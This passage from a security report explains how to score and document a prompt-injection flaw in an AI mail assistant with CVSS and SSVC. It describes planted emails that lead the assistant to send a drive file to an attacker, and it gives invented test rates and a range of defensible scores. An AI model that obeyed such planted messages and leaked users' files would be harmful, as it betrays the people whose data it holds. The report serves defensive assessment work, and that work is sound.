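A reviewer can record defences in the environmental metrics. If the firm switched on approval for attachments, the reviewer could change User Interaction to Active, because the theft would then need the user's approval. A filter that blocks known injection attempts could justify setting Attack Complexity to High, as an intrusion prevention system does in FIRST's guide. FIRST recommends validating a control before lowering a score for it. For the mail assistant, that means running it and checking that the approval request appears.

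These adjustments let an optimistic reviewer lower a score a great deal. In FIRST's guide, several defences and the absence of a known exploit together reduce the network device's score from 9.3 to 0.1. The vector should accompany the score because it lets readers spot inconsistencies. In one of the guide's tables, for example, the text describes a flaw with no reported exploits, but the vector records a proof of concept.

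The NVD assesses neither group, and FIRST notes that organisations have to produce most environmental data themselves, which takes considerable work.

### A report entry for the mail assistant

The entry below gives the score and the information a reader needs to challenge it. The test results are invented. Existing guidance calls for the elements marked "published". No standard cited here requires those marked "inference", but the evidence on disagreement and testing supports them.

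| Element | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Score and vector | 7.5 (High), from the CVSS 3.1 base metrics only. The vector, written out: a Network attack of Low complexity, with no privileges or user interaction needed and Scope Unchanged; High loss of confidentiality, and no loss of integrity or availability. | Published: FIRST |
| Reasons for disputed choices | No user interaction, because the user never made a decision about the message. Scope unchanged, because the assistant already had access to the drive. Low complexity, because a sender can easily try again. | Inference |
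| Range of defensible scores | 5.3 to 8.6 (Medium to High) | Inference |
| Action | Out-of-cycle: public proof of concept, specialist, significant | Published, but only as a draft: CERT/CC |
| Evidence status | Seen in the code and reproduced in a test. No known use by attackers. | Inference |
| Model and configuration | Exact versions of the model, standing instructions, skills and mail server; all permissions; approval switched off | Inference |
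| Attempts | 12 planted messages, 25 runs each. The assistant sent the file in 27 of 300 runs, all with the same four messages. It sent nothing in 50 runs without a planted message. | Inference |
| Not tested | Text in images, notes planted in memory, attackers who adapt, the mail server's own code | Published in part: NIST asks for a record of risks that an organisation can't or won't measure |

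The range comes from the eight combinations of the three disputed choices. The executable-rules framework is a partial precedent. It recommends recording a range when people disagree about impact and using the higher end in summaries. For a firm that fixes everything scored 7.0 or more, the choice of attack complexity matters most. Changing it to High lowers the score to 5.9, and no combination with High complexity scores above 6.8. Changing only user interaction lowers the score to 6.5, but if Scope is also Changed, the score is 7.4 and the firm would still fix the flaw.

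The evidence status has three levels: seen in the code, reproduced in a test, and exploited in use. SSVC and CVSS both rate exploitation by what is publicly known, so neither has a separate category for an attack that only the reviewer has reproduced. The difference between the first two levels matters because many attack paths that look possible in the code fail when tried, as Lv and colleagues found.

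Recording results for each message also shows how much the success rate varies between messages. The overall rate is 9 percent, but the four messages that worked did so in 27 of their 100 runs. An attacker who found one of them would succeed much more often than the overall rate suggests. The entry needs to include the configuration because changing the model alone can greatly alter these rates.

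### The costs of a fuller entry

Thirty entries like this would make a long report, and a busy manager might read only the scores. The reviewer can shorten the report by describing the model and configuration once and giving the full reasoning only where it could change a decision. For example, one number is enough under the payment card industry's threshold of 4.0 because the disputed choices don't affect the decision, but they do affect it under a threshold of 7.0.

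Fuller entries are also harder to compare than single scores. A buyer may see that one assistant leaked a file in 9 percent of runs and another in 3 percent, but the second tester may have written weaker attack messages. The buyer could ask both vendors to run the same attacks the same number of times, but this costs money and requires their cooperation. Even single scores of 7.5 and 6.5 may differ only because two reviewers disagreed about how to rate user interaction.

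Some rules and contracts will still require one number. The reviewer can report it with its vector and label, and put the range in the next column. Always reporting the top of the range is cautious, but it moves more findings into the High and Critical bands and makes it harder to decide what to fix first. Choosing a point in the range after seeing the threshold is worse, because the reviewer can then pick whichever result the client wants. An organisation can prevent this by writing down its rule for disputed choices before the review begins.

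Replacing scores with actions doesn't remove the pressure to simplify. Wiley expects CISA's deadlines to spread into government contracts and warns that people may mistake them for a schedule that every organisation should follow. A supplier could then have three days to fix a flaw because of two debatable answers, and the contract might not record those answers. *SSVC.pm* (2026), which describes a software library for SSVC, shows how to list each answer in a compact, dated string, much like a CVSS vector.
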